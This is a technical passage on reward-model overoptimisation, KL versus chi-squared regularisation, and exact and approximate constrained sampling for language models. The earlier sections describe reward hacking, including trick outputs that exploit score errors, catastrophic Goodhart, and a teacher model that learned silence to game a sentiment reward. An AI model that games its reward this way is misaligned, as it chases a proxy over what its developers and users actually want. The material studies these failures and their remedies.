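Many scores come from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. Overoptimisation occurs when stronger optimisation keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls.

Suppose, for example, that one story in a thousand contains a trick that earns a score of 4, although readers would rate it 0. The other stories are dull, fair or gripping in roughly the earlier proportions, and the reward model scores them correctly. Readers give the base model's stories an average rating of 0.70. Tilting at β = 0.6 raises this to 1.51, mostly by making gripping stories more common. The rating then falls to 0.67 at β = 1/3 and 0.13 at β = 0.25, even as the average score keeps rising, because trick stories come to make up most of the output.

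Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in language models in 2023. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. The gold score first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence and then declined, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. It adds that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the process but helps less each time.

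Aouad and colleagues ask how large the KL budget should be for a given amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the true scores of different outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, no method can raise the average true score by more than

σ √( 2 min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where p is the fraction of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The data term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of that many normal draws lies about σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above the mean.

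The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. To test this law, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. This fit is better than one might expect, because the theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about other outputs, while real reward models generalise.

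No budget makes a score useful if the score is unrelated to quality. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on a score for surface features of its answers. The score rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

A developer can check for both problems before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that tilting by r changes the average of any second score s by the covariance, under the base model, between s(y) and the weight exp(r(y)/β)/Z. If people rate a batch of base-model outputs, the developer can use their ratings as s to estimate the true gain in quality at each β. The estimated gain stays near zero at every β if r is unrelated to quality, and it falls at small β if the highest values of r are misleading. Like the estimates used to fit λ, this one becomes unreliable when the tilt is strong. It also misses bad outputs that score highly but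 are too rare to appear in the batch.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, averaging n reward models shrinks the gap between the steered model's reward and the ideal at a rate of 1/√n. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the reward models share.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues prove that, for some scores, even a tiny KL divergence doesn't guarantee that a high score reflects true quality. They treat the score as true quality plus an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target average score, some other distribution reaches it with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

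We can construct one by raising the total probability of all outputs that score above some high threshold t to c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the average score, since each of these outputs scores above t. The KL divergence from the base distribution is about (c/t) ln( (c/t) / P(r > t) ), where P(r > t) is the base probability of a score above t. If P(r > t) is 1/t³ and c is 10, the divergence is 0.02 nats at t = 10,000 and 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. If P(r > t) is e^(−t) instead, the divergence stays near 10 nats however high we set t.

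If true quality is light-tailed, a distribution this close to the base model cannot have much higher average quality, even as its score rises without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In this case Z is infinite for every positive λ, so the tilted distribution does not exist.

One remedy is to use a bounded score, such as a yes-or-no verifier, which can't cause this particular failure. Clipping a graded score also works, but it can remove real information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose reward, if clipped, would no longer reflect the full size of very large gains or losses.

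They also found little sign of heavy tails in existing reward models. On 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model, the scores of the reward model Starling 7B-alpha followed a roughly normal distribution, which is light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring text found a sequence that scored 1.9 above the average, but it was extremely improbable. Using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the base distribution and raise the average score by about 0.02. The search covered only a small part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out worse cases.

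If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β raises true quality without limit. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the score is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling outputs with large positive errors, and selecting for them brings average quality back to the middle. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and quality explains the overoptimisation seen in 2023, since the reward models they examined were light-tailed.

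### When the base model is an imitation

A developer may trust the base model only because it imitates people who would never do certain things. The developer then needs the steered model to stay close to those people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a small divergence from the base model doesn't guarantee a small divergence from the people it imitates.

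Training a model to predict human text minimises KL(people ‖ model), which penalises the model heavily for missing things people do, but much less for giving small probabilities to things they never do. Suppose the model gives one of these actions a probability of one in a million. Steering can raise that to 16% while the steered model's KL divergence from the original model is only 1.76 nats. Its KL divergence from people is infinite, because they never take the action.

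Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours the simple ones. The argument has four steps:

1. In an unprecedented situation, the predictor cannot rule out that people will start following some new rule, because a hypothesis that includes the rule fits all past data equally well.
2. The predictor penalises that hypothesis only for the extra length of the program that describes it, so a simple rule keeps a noticeable share of the probability.
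3. "Get nearly the highest possible score from now on" is a simple rule if the score and the triggering event are simple to describe.
4. A steered model can therefore switch to that rule for a one-off KL cost, which does not grow with how long it then follows the rule.

More training data helps very little. With more data, the model must wait for a more complex unprecedented event, but the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

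They then looked for similar behaviour in a real model. Mixtral, an open language model, played a teacher in a 256-token chat with an unmodified copy of itself as the student, and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. With a total budget of 20 nats, the trained teacher learned to say nothing, because silence led to empty replies, which scored a neutral 0.5. The first few silences used much of the budget, but after them more silence was the likely continuation and used almost none of it. With 10 nats, the teacher moved toward the same behaviour with moderate success. An AI judge preferred the base model's conversations to those of the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

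A total KL budget of 10 nats is enough to guarantee any behaviour that the base model shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who responds to every remark with silence. Lengthening the chat with the same total budget lowered the KL divergence per token but did not make silence less frequent. They therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence instead of the per-token figure.

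The experiment doesn't show that high-scoring strategies are generally simple, so it supports only part of the theory. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people gives it. When these probabilities sum to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that the imitator requests help from a person. If the true model of the people is among the plausible ones, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the people. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator for large language models.

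### Chi-squared penalties

Another remedy is to penalise large ratios more heavily. The chi-squared (χ²) divergence,

D(p ‖ a) = ½ Σ a(y) ( p(y)/a(y) − 1 )²,

grows with the square of the ratio instead of its logarithm. Suppose that in the verifier example we limit a single measure of closeness, and set the limit to the value that the tilt itself has. The table shows how far each limit would let a one-in-a-million output rise. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of outputs.

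| Measure limited | Value for the tilt | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio p(y)/a(y) | 9 | 0.0009% |
| χ² divergence | 3.56 | 0.27% |
| KL divergence | 1.76 nats | 16% |
| Total variation distance | 0.8 | 80% |

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, favour χ² because it limits how much a reward model's error can grow after steering. If a reward model's root-mean-square error on base-model outputs is ε, its average absolute error on the steered model's outputs is at most ε√(1 + 2D). For the tilt in the table, the bound is 2.85ε. A KL limit gives no comparable guarantee, because most of the steered model's outputs could come from the rare cases the reward model gets wrong.

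χPO changes one line of DPO to penalise the sum of the χ² and KL divergences. If scores range from 0 to R, the ideal solution multiplies no probability by more than about 1 + R/β, while a KL penalty alone allows up to about e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000. As with KL, outputs with equal scores keep the same relative probabilities as in the base model.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has four possible outputs. One is safe, with a base probability of one half and a true score of 0.5. Two are rare and happen to be missing from the preference data. One of these has a true score of 1 and the other 0, but the reward model swaps their scores. The fourth output scores 0. If each rare output has a base probability of 1 in 2,000 and β is 0.05, the KL penalty alone gives the bad rare output a probability of 96%. The combined penalty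 gives it 0.5% and the safe output over 99%.

A larger β would also have helped here, since at β = 0.15 the KL penalty alone gives the safe output a probability of 94%. Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate case in which no β works well for the KL penalty. Their guarantee for χPO requires, among other conditions, that the trainable models can represent the ideal solution. The best β also depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know, and Huang and colleagues offer no way to find it from data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for another method, PEPO, in the simplified case of finitely many prompts and responses.

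With a yes-or-no verifier and a fixed target rate, KL and χ² penalties give the same ideal distribution but need different values of β to produce it. For a property with a base rate of 0.001, reaching 90% means multiplying the probability of each passing output by 900. This requires a β of 0.11 with a KL penalty and about 0.0011 with the combined penalty.

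## Sampling under a yes-or-no constraint

When every output must pass a verifier, the target is the filtered model g, which gives each passing output y the probability a(y)/A₁. Sampling exactly from g takes a lot of computation when few outputs pass. The usual shortcut, token masking, takes little computation but samples from a different distribution.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws a complete output from the base model, runs the verifier, and repeats until an output passes. A single draw gives a particular passing output y with probability a(y) and some passing output with probability A₁, so the final result is y with probability a(y)/A₁. The method is therefore exact, and it works with any verifier, even one that can only test finished outputs.

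Rejection sampling takes 1/A₁ draws on average, where A₁ is the probability that an output from the base model passes. Since the filtered model's KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/A₁), the average number of draws grows exponentially with that divergence. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for SQLite database test files that followed a given grammar, a set of rules defining which strings are well formed. Only 2 of 500 outputs followed it. At that rate, a valid file takes 250 draws on average, and one file in a hundred takes more than 1,100. Training the model to pass more often reduces the number of draws, and a final rejection step can correct the bias that training introduces.

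Rejection sampling can also meet a soft target exactly. For each output, the software picks "pass" with probability μ and "fail" otherwise, then draws from the model until it gets an output that matches. The methods below can produce the passing outputs with less computation.

Many verifiers can detect a failure before the output is complete. Stopping generation at that point saves time and leaves the distribution unchanged, provided the next draw starts from the beginning.

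### Token masking

Token masking redraws only the token that would break the constraint and keeps everything before it. At each step, the software sets the probability of every such token to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. For example, if the output must be a JSON object, the mask removes every first token that doesn't open one. Widely used tools such as Outlines and XGrammar work this way. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a slowdown of only 8%.

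They illustrate the bias with a model that gives all eight three-bit strings equal probability, under the constraint that exactly one bit is 1. Masking still makes the first bit 0 or 1 with equal probability, so 100 gets probability 1/2, while 010 and 001 get 1/4 each.

| String | Base model | Probability of allowed bits at each step | Masking | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
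| 010 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The middle column explains the difference. Let mₜ be the total probability that the base model gives to the allowed tokens at step t. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, show that masking produces a passing output y with probability

a(y) / (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ).

The filtered model divides every passing output's probability by the same number, A₁. Masking divides by a number that varies between outputs. The more often the base model would have broken the constraint along an output's path, the more masking favours that output.

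*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) gives an example from programming. A model had to complete a PyTorch call that computes the rank of a matrix. It assigned a probability of 57% to `matrix_rank`, which the installed version no longer supported, 19% to the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. Under the filtered model, the replacement would be about 96 times as likely as `matrix_power`. Masking gave `matrix_power` 58% and the replacement 20%. The mask had to allow the opening token `matrix` because some valid names start with it. Once the model had written `matrix_`, the mask removed `rank` and left only names the model had rated unlikely.

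Masking can also fail to produce a valid output within a length limit. A model writing JSON can keep opening braces, each allowed by the mask, until it has no tokens left to close them.

### The correct next-token rule

The future validity of a prefix, F, is the probability that the base model will produce a passing output if it continues from that prefix. For the empty prefix, F is A₁. Under the filtered model, the total probability of all outputs that begin with a given prefix is

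a(prefix) × F(prefix) / A₁.

Dividing this quantity for a prefix with one more token by the same quantity without that token gives the filtered model's next-token probabilities:

g(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) = a(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) × F(y₁…yₜ) / F(y₁…yₜ₋₁).

We multiply each token's probability by F, the chance that a valid completion follows, then rescale. In the three-bit example, F is 1/2 after a first bit of 0 and 1/4 after a first bit of 1. The first bit should therefore be 0 two-thirds of the time, which gives each valid string a probability of 1/3.

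*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng et al., 2026) points out that masking treats F as 1 for every allowed token. Masking gives the right probabilities at a step exactly when F is the same for all the allowed tokens. It is harmless when only one token is allowed, however unlikely that token was, because every valid output from that point must continue with it.

Computing F exactly is often infeasible. Nie and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as balanced brackets. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The result holds even if the base model chooses each token independently. If all strings of a given length are equally likely, F is the fraction of completions that are valid, so computing it requires counting the valid completions.

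Approximations are least reliable when valid completions are rare. Suppose every estimate of F is within δ of the true value, and F̄ is the average of F over the allowed tokens under masking. Then the total variation distance from the correct next-token distribution is at most δ/(F̄ − δ). With δ = 0.001, this bound is about 0.002 when F̄ is 0.5, but it is 1 when F̄ is 0.002, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

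### Learning from dead ends

In 2024, Kanghee Park and colleagues proposed an algorithm called ASAp, short for adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures, as part of their work on grammar-aligned decoding. It learns F from its own earlier samples:

1. Assume that F is 1 for every valid prefix that no sample has reached.
2. Generate an output with the correct next-token rule, using the current estimates of F.
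3. Find the tokens that the grammar ruled out along the way, and lower the estimates for all the prefixes that led to them.
4. Use the new estimates for the next output.

The estimates start too high and fall toward the true values, so ASAp is exact in the limit of many samples but may be badly skewed before then. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that it can need thousands of samples to start converging. On their SQLite task, 100 ASAp samples were further from the filtered model than samples from plain masking. The records of dead ends can also become very large. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a single sample took about 84 minutes with a full grammar for SQL, the standard database query language.

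AdapTrack maintains similar estimates but also uses them to revise the output it is writing. If a newly found dead end lowers the probability of an earlier token from p to p′, the algorithm keeps that token with probability p′/p and otherwise backtracks and chooses another. In the PyTorch example, the probability of `matrix` falls from 60% to 0.55% once the software rules out `matrix_rank`, so the algorithm almost always backtracks and tries another name.

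Li and colleagues prove that AdapTrack preserves the base model's probability ratios among the sequences it has explored during decoding. It still overestimates F on unexplored branches, so a single run is not exact. In the three-bit example, it returns 100 with probability 5/18 (about 0.28), compared with 0.5 for masking and 0.33 for the filtered model.

In a test of AdapTrack, code models had to call 419 TensorFlow functions that version 2 of the library keeps only under longer names. AdapTrack and masking could both check which names existed. When DeepSeek Coder 6.7B took the most likely token at each step, it gave the right name 11% of the time with masking and 51% with AdapTrack. Across the four models tested, AdapTrack needed about 60% more model calls than masking on this task, and about 20% more when the shorter names were valid.

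### Correcting masked outputs

Another approach is to generate outputs with masking and correct their probabilities afterwards. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which repeatedly proposes a change to a sample and accepts or rejects it:

1. Generate an output y with masking.
2. Choose a position in y, keep the tokens before it, and regenerate the rest with masking to get a proposal y′.
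3. Replace y with y′ with probability min(1, a(y′) q(y | y′) / (a(y) q(y′ | y))), where q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and return the current output.

The unknown base rate A₁ cancels out of the acceptance rule. If step 2 always regenerates the whole output, the ratio in step 3 is m₁ × … × mₙ for y′ divided by the same product for y. In the three-bit example, the algorithm always accepts a move from 100 to 001 but accepts the reverse move only half the time. The probability of 100 falls from 0.5 to 0.375 after one step and 0.344 after two, approaching one third.

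Every intermediate output is valid, and the output distribution approaches that of the filtered model as the number of steps grows. If step 2 always has some chance of regenerating the whole output, the total variation distance from the filtered model never increases. Each step requires up to one additional generation.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues tested the method on fuzzing, which searches for bugs by running software on many variations of some starting inputs. They generated 100 starting files with each sampling method and ran a fuzzer on SQLite in five one-hour trials. The fuzzer reached 33.7% of the program's code branches with files from their best ten-step MCMC variant, 29.9% with ASAp and 28.3% with masking. Another variant was closer to the filtered model, so closeness alone doesn't explain the improvement.

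Masking can be slow if the software has to test each of 100,000 possible tokens separately. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids most of these tests. The method draws a token from the base model and tests it. If the token fails, the method removes it from the pool and draws again until one passes. The accepted token has exactly the same distribution as under masking.

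Correcting the whole output requires mₜ, which the software no longer knows because it has not tested every token. The algorithm therefore continues drawing until a second token passes. It then estimates mₜ as

(1 − ρ) / (n + 1),

where ρ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first acceptance, and n is the number rejected in both rounds. The average of this estimate is exactly mₜ. Multiplying the estimates for all steps gives each output a weight that offsets masking's bias. Sequential Monte Carlo, which generates several outputs in parallel and copies or drops them according to their weights, then approaches the filtered model as the number of parallel outputs grows.

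The number of tests depends on how much the constraint changes the next-token distribution. The KL divergence from the masked distribution to the base distribution at one step is −ln mₜ, and simple rejection needs 1/mₜ draws on average. The adaptive version needs fewer because it never retests a failed token. On a benchmark of over 400 text patterns, it usually tested 2 or 3 tokens per step, and more where the divergence was larger. Generating an output without the weight correction took 0.13 seconds, compared with 6.91 seconds for full masking, and accuracy was about the same.

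### Estimating future validity in advance

A third approach is to estimate F before generation starts. Dang and colleagues first address the length limit. They represent the constraint as a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads tokens. Working backward from the end, they calculate which states can still reach a valid ending in the tokens that remain, and mask every token that leads to any other state. This guarantees a valid output but does not remove the bias between valid outputs. In the three-bit example, it gives the same result as ordinary masking.

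To reduce the bias, they train a hidden Markov model to imitate the base model. This is a much simpler model, in which each token depends only on a hidden state with finitely many values. Combined with the automaton, it allows exact calculation of its own future validity. The sampler then chooses tokens in proportion to

a(token)^w × h(token)^(1 − w),

where h is the hidden Markov model's next-token distribution given the constraint, and w is a weight that the developer tunes. By itself this is a heuristic, but with sequential Monte Carlo it is exact in the limit.

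On 1,000 requests to call a software function in JSON format, the method answered 71.6% correctly with 16 parallel outputs, while masking answered 69.7% correctly with the same number. Generating the training samples took about 2 GPU hours, and training the hidden Markov model took up to 3 more. Generation was 3 to 10 times slower than without a constraint, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model.

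Özgü and colleagues train a small classifier instead of imitating the whole base model. The classifier predicts whether an output will parse from the next token and the states of the parser and lexer, which masking software already has. The parser tracks the position within the grammar, and the lexer tracks partly written words and symbols. For training data, the researchers generate 1,000 unconstrained outputs and label each by whether it parses. During generation, they multiply each allowed token's probability by the classifier's prediction.

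This is a heuristic, because two prefixes with the same parser and lexer states can have different values of F. Training the classifier takes at most five minutes, and generation takes at most 1.25 times as long as masking. On 14 grammars for bit-vector expressions, the KL divergence from the filtered model to the sampler averaged 0.04 nats with a logistic regression, down from 0.16, with improvements on 12 of the grammars. On four SQL queries the results were mixed, and masking remained best on one.

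### Speculative decoding preserves the bias

Speculative decoding runs a large model faster. A small model proposes tokens, and the software accepts each one with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the large and small models give it. After a rejection, the software draws a replacement so that the final tokens follow the large model's distribution exactly, which is why developers call the method lossless.

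If the software masks both models, p is the large model's masked distribution. Nie and colleagues prove that the output then follows p, so speculative decoding reproduces the bias of masking exactly. In 33 combinations of model and constraint, the samples were within a total variation distance of 0.007 of p.

The distance from the filtered model could be much larger. For strings of balanced brackets up to 16 characters long, it was 0.996 out of a maximum of 1 with Qwen3-8B. This case is extreme because, without a mask, the model writes such a string only about once in ten million attempts. With JSON formats that allowed 3 to 24 valid strings, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

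The solution is to replace p with the corrected next-token distribution. For small JSON formats, Nie and colleagues computed F exactly by listing every valid string. Their speculative decoder then came within a distance of 0.0052 of the filtered model and accepted 95% of proposed tokens on average. Estimates that need less computation are less dependable. Looking one token ahead reduced the distance by 14% for brackets in a toy model, but increased it for all three JSON formats in the same comparison.

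### Effects on task accuracy

Lipkin and colleagues compared unconstrained generation, masking without correction, and their weight correction applied to five parallel outputs. They scored molecules on how drug-like they were and everything else on accuracy.

| Task | Unconstrained | Masking | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| JSON documents | 68.3% | 78.1% | 90.3% |
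| Planning goals | 3.2% | 18.0% | 52.8% |
| Molecules | 15.0% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| Text patterns | 57.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% |

For molecules and text patterns, the token checks allow a prefix only if some valid completion exists, and the correction makes no real difference. In the other tasks, the checks can allow a prefix that has no valid completion, so some of the improvement there probably comes from avoiding invalid outputs rather than from restoring the relative probabilities of valid ones. This is especially likely for JSON, where the score measures only whether the document is valid.

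The correction can also lower accuracy if it relies on a poor estimate of F. On 500 SQL questions, Dang and colleagues' hidden Markov method scored 56.2% with one output, compared with 59.8% for masking. With eight parallel outputs, it scored 69.1%, compared with 67.2% for masking. AdapTrack's gains were smaller on general programming than on the renamed TensorFlow functions. On HumanEval, it raised Qwen2.5 Coder 7B's score from 64% with masking to 69%.

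Larger losses occur when a format leaves no room for reasoning. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only a JSON object containing the answer. With masking, it answered 27, although the solution is 14. In their remedy, draft-conditioned decoding, the model first writes an unconstrained draft, then produces the JSON with masking while the draft is in its prompt. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model from 15.2% to 39.0%. Across six models and four datasets, average accuracy rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

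Reddy and colleagues attribute these losses to the low probability of the formatting tokens that masking forces on the model. But in the equation example, every valid output has the same formatting before the answer, so forcing those tokens cannot change the answers' relative probabilities. The filtered model would also have to answer without writing out its working, and would probably make similar mistakes. Draft-conditioned decoding first generates a draft and adds it to the prompt. This improves accuracy by changing the base distribution, so the method does not sample from the filtered model for the original prompt.

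*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) instead retrains the model to work well under a mask. The reward favours outputs to which the original model assigns high probability and from which it can reconstruct the input. Retraining improved on masked decoding by an average of 9.8 points across sign-language transcription, text classification and finding names in text. On transcription and finding names, it matched or beat samplers that use ten times as much generation to approximate the filtered model. The filtered model is not always the best target when a user needs one correct answer instead of a representative sample.

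## Sampling toward a soft score

A graded score doesn't rule out any output, so a sampler can't just discard failures. To sample from the tilted distribution p(y) = a(y) exp(λ r(y)) / Z without retraining, it has to reweight the base model's outputs in proportion to exp(λ r(y)), so that high-scoring ones appear more often. The simplest methods choose among finished outputs. Others also score partial outputs, so they can abandon unpromising ones early.

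### Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. If it breaks ties at random, outputs with equal scores keep their relative probabilities under the base model, because they differ only in how often the base model draws them.

With a verifier, the result fails only if all N draws fail, so the pass rate is

μ = 1 − (1 − A₁)^N.

At a base rate of 0.1, N = 22 gives a pass rate of 90.2%. The resulting distribution is exactly the tilt with that pass rate, because passing and failing outputs keep their relative proportions within each group. Stopping at the first pass doesn't change the distribution, and it reduces the average number of draws from 22 to μ/A₁, or about 9.

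The same N gives different strengths on different prompts. With N = 22, the odds of passing rise by a factor of 24 if the base rate is 1%, 82 if it is 10%, and 4 million if it is 50%.

Many papers give the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model as ln N − (N − 1)/N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when ties are rare, because an output that outscores a fraction F of the base model's outputs then becomes about N × F^(N−1) times as likely, and the logarithm of this factor, averaged over best-of-N's outputs, is ln N − (N − 1)/N. The bound is loose for a pass/fail verifier, which produces many ties. If 10% of the base model's outputs pass and N = 22, the bound is 2.14 nats but the true divergence is 1.76 nats. As N increases, the bound grows without limit,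 while the true divergence never exceeds the filtered model's 2.30 nats.

### Graded scores and soft best-of-N

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while the tilt also uses their sizes. The table compares the two methods for the stories that readers rate dull (0), fair (1) or gripping (2).

| Distribution | Dull | Fair | Gripping | Average rating | KL to base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
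| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.70 | 0 |
| Best of 2 | 25% | 39% | 36% | 1.11 | 0.141 |
| Tilt with the same average | 28.6% | 31.9% | 39.6% | 1.11 | 0.129 |

The tilt multiplies the odds of fair over dull and of gripping over fair by the same factor, 1.86. Best-of-2 multiplies the first by 2.6 and the second by 1.38. It would give the same result if gripping stories scored 10 instead of 2, which is an advantage when only the order of the scores is meaningful. Best-of-N also never makes an output more than N times as likely as under the base model. A 1/N-quantilizer has the same cap, which limits how much a flawed score can favor any output.

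The two methods do agree for some scores. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares the factor N × F^(N−1) with the tilt's exp(λ r)/Z. They are equal when the gap between the maximum score and an output's score is exponentially distributed with mean (N − 1)/λ. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that drawing the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution gives nearly the same result as the tilt.

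*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes drawing N outputs and picking one with probability proportional to exp(λ r(y)). This approaches the tilt for any score as N grows. An output's chance of selection depends only on its own score and the scores of the other outputs drawn, so outputs with equal scores keep their base ratios at every N. A small N only affects how much probability moves between outputs with different scores.

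The KL divergence from the tilt to the soft best-of-N distribution is at most

ln(1 + C²/N),

where C is the standard deviation of exp(λ r(y)) under the base model divided by its mean. For a verifier with a base rate of 0.1 and a target of 90%, C² is 7.1, so 139 draws are enough to guarantee a divergence below 0.05 nats. With only 22 draws, soft best-of-N passes about 80% of the time. Plain best-of-22 reaches 90%, so the soft version is worth using only for graded scores. Strong tilts can require far more draws. At λ = 10, the general guarantee for scores between 0 and 1 requires 110,000 draws for the same accuracy.

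### Rejection and importance resampling

If the highest possible score, r_max, is known, rejection sampling can sample exactly from the tilted distribution. The software draws y from the base model, accepts it with probability exp(λ(r(y) − r_max)), and otherwise tries again. The average number of draws is exp(λ r_max)/Z, which is also the factor by which the tilt raises the probability of a top-scoring output. The average is 9 draws in the verifier example and 2.2 for the stories when the target average score is 1.2. It can be in the thousands for a strong tilt toward rare outputs.

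Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, reduce the number of draws by giving up exactness. Their method draws from a proposal distribution q, such as the base model with a helpful prompt added, and accepts y with probability

min( 1, a(y) exp(λ r(y)) / (c × q(y)) ).

Lowering c raises the acceptance rate, but outputs for which a(y) exp(λ r(y))/q(y) exceeds c then appear too rarely. The total variation distance from the target is at most the target probability of those outputs. The developer can estimate both the distance and the acceptance rate from samples and use them to choose c.

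Importance resampling also draws from a proposal q. It takes N outputs, gives each the weight a(y) exp(λ r(y))/q(y), and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. If q is the base model, this is soft best-of-N. The closer q is to the target, the more even the weights become, and if q equals the target, one draw is enough. If q is neither the base model nor the target, even outputs with equal scores keep their base ratios only approximately at finite N.

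Loula, LeBrun and colleagues note in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) that the number of draws needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between target and proposal. That divergence tends to grow with the length of the output. Suppose a program has ten lines, each independently correct with probability one half. Finding a correct program by drawing complete drafts takes 1,024 drafts on average, or about 10,000 lines. Checking each line as it is drawn, and redrawing it until it is correct, takes about 20 lines.

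### Sequential Monte Carlo

In real text, later parts depend on earlier ones, so choosing each line separately would bias the result in the same way as token masking. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) corrects this bias with weights, and it also has versions for diffusion models. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) applied SMC to large language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. Their method uses about as much compute as beam search, a standard method that also develops several partial outputs together.

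SMC keeps N partial outputs, called particles, and needs a provisional score ψ for each:

1. Start with N empty particles of equal weight, and set ψ to 1 for the empty output.
2. Extend each particle by one token drawn from the proposal q.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by a(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) / q(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁), and by ψ(y₁…yₜ) / ψ(y₁…yₜ₋₁).
4. If the weights have become too uneven, draw N particles with replacement in proportion to weight and make the weights equal again. This resampling step copies promising particles and drops others.
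5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every particle is finished. For a particle's last token, use exp(λ r(y)) in place of ψ(y₁…yₜ).
6. Return one particle, chosen in proportion to weight.

The provisional scores cancel when we multiply the weight updates together. For example, the second update divides by the ψ(y₁) that the first multiplied by. The limiting distribution for large N is therefore the tilt for any ψ that never gives zero to a prefix that could still lead to an acceptable output, and a bad choice among these only makes SMC less efficient.

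The usual measure of unevenness in step 4 is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². With one particle of weight 11 and nine of weight 1, it is 20²/130, or about 3.1. Loula and colleagues give N/3 as an example of a threshold below which to resample, which is about 3.3 for ten particles, so these would be resampled. The heaviest particle would then get 5.5 of the ten places on average.

### Learned look-ahead functions

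The best choice for ψ is the average of exp(λ r(y)) over all the ways the base model might complete the prefix. For a verifier, this average is

ψ* = 1 + (e^λ − 1) × F,

where F is the future validity of the prefix, the chance that the base model's completion will pass. Suppose e^λ = 81 and a story can open in two ways, one leading to a pass 40% of the time and the other 5%. Their ψ* values are 33 and 5, so the tilted model multiplies the odds of the first opening over the second by 6.6. If the proposal also draws tokens in proportion to a × ψ*, all weights are equal and a single particle is an exact sample.

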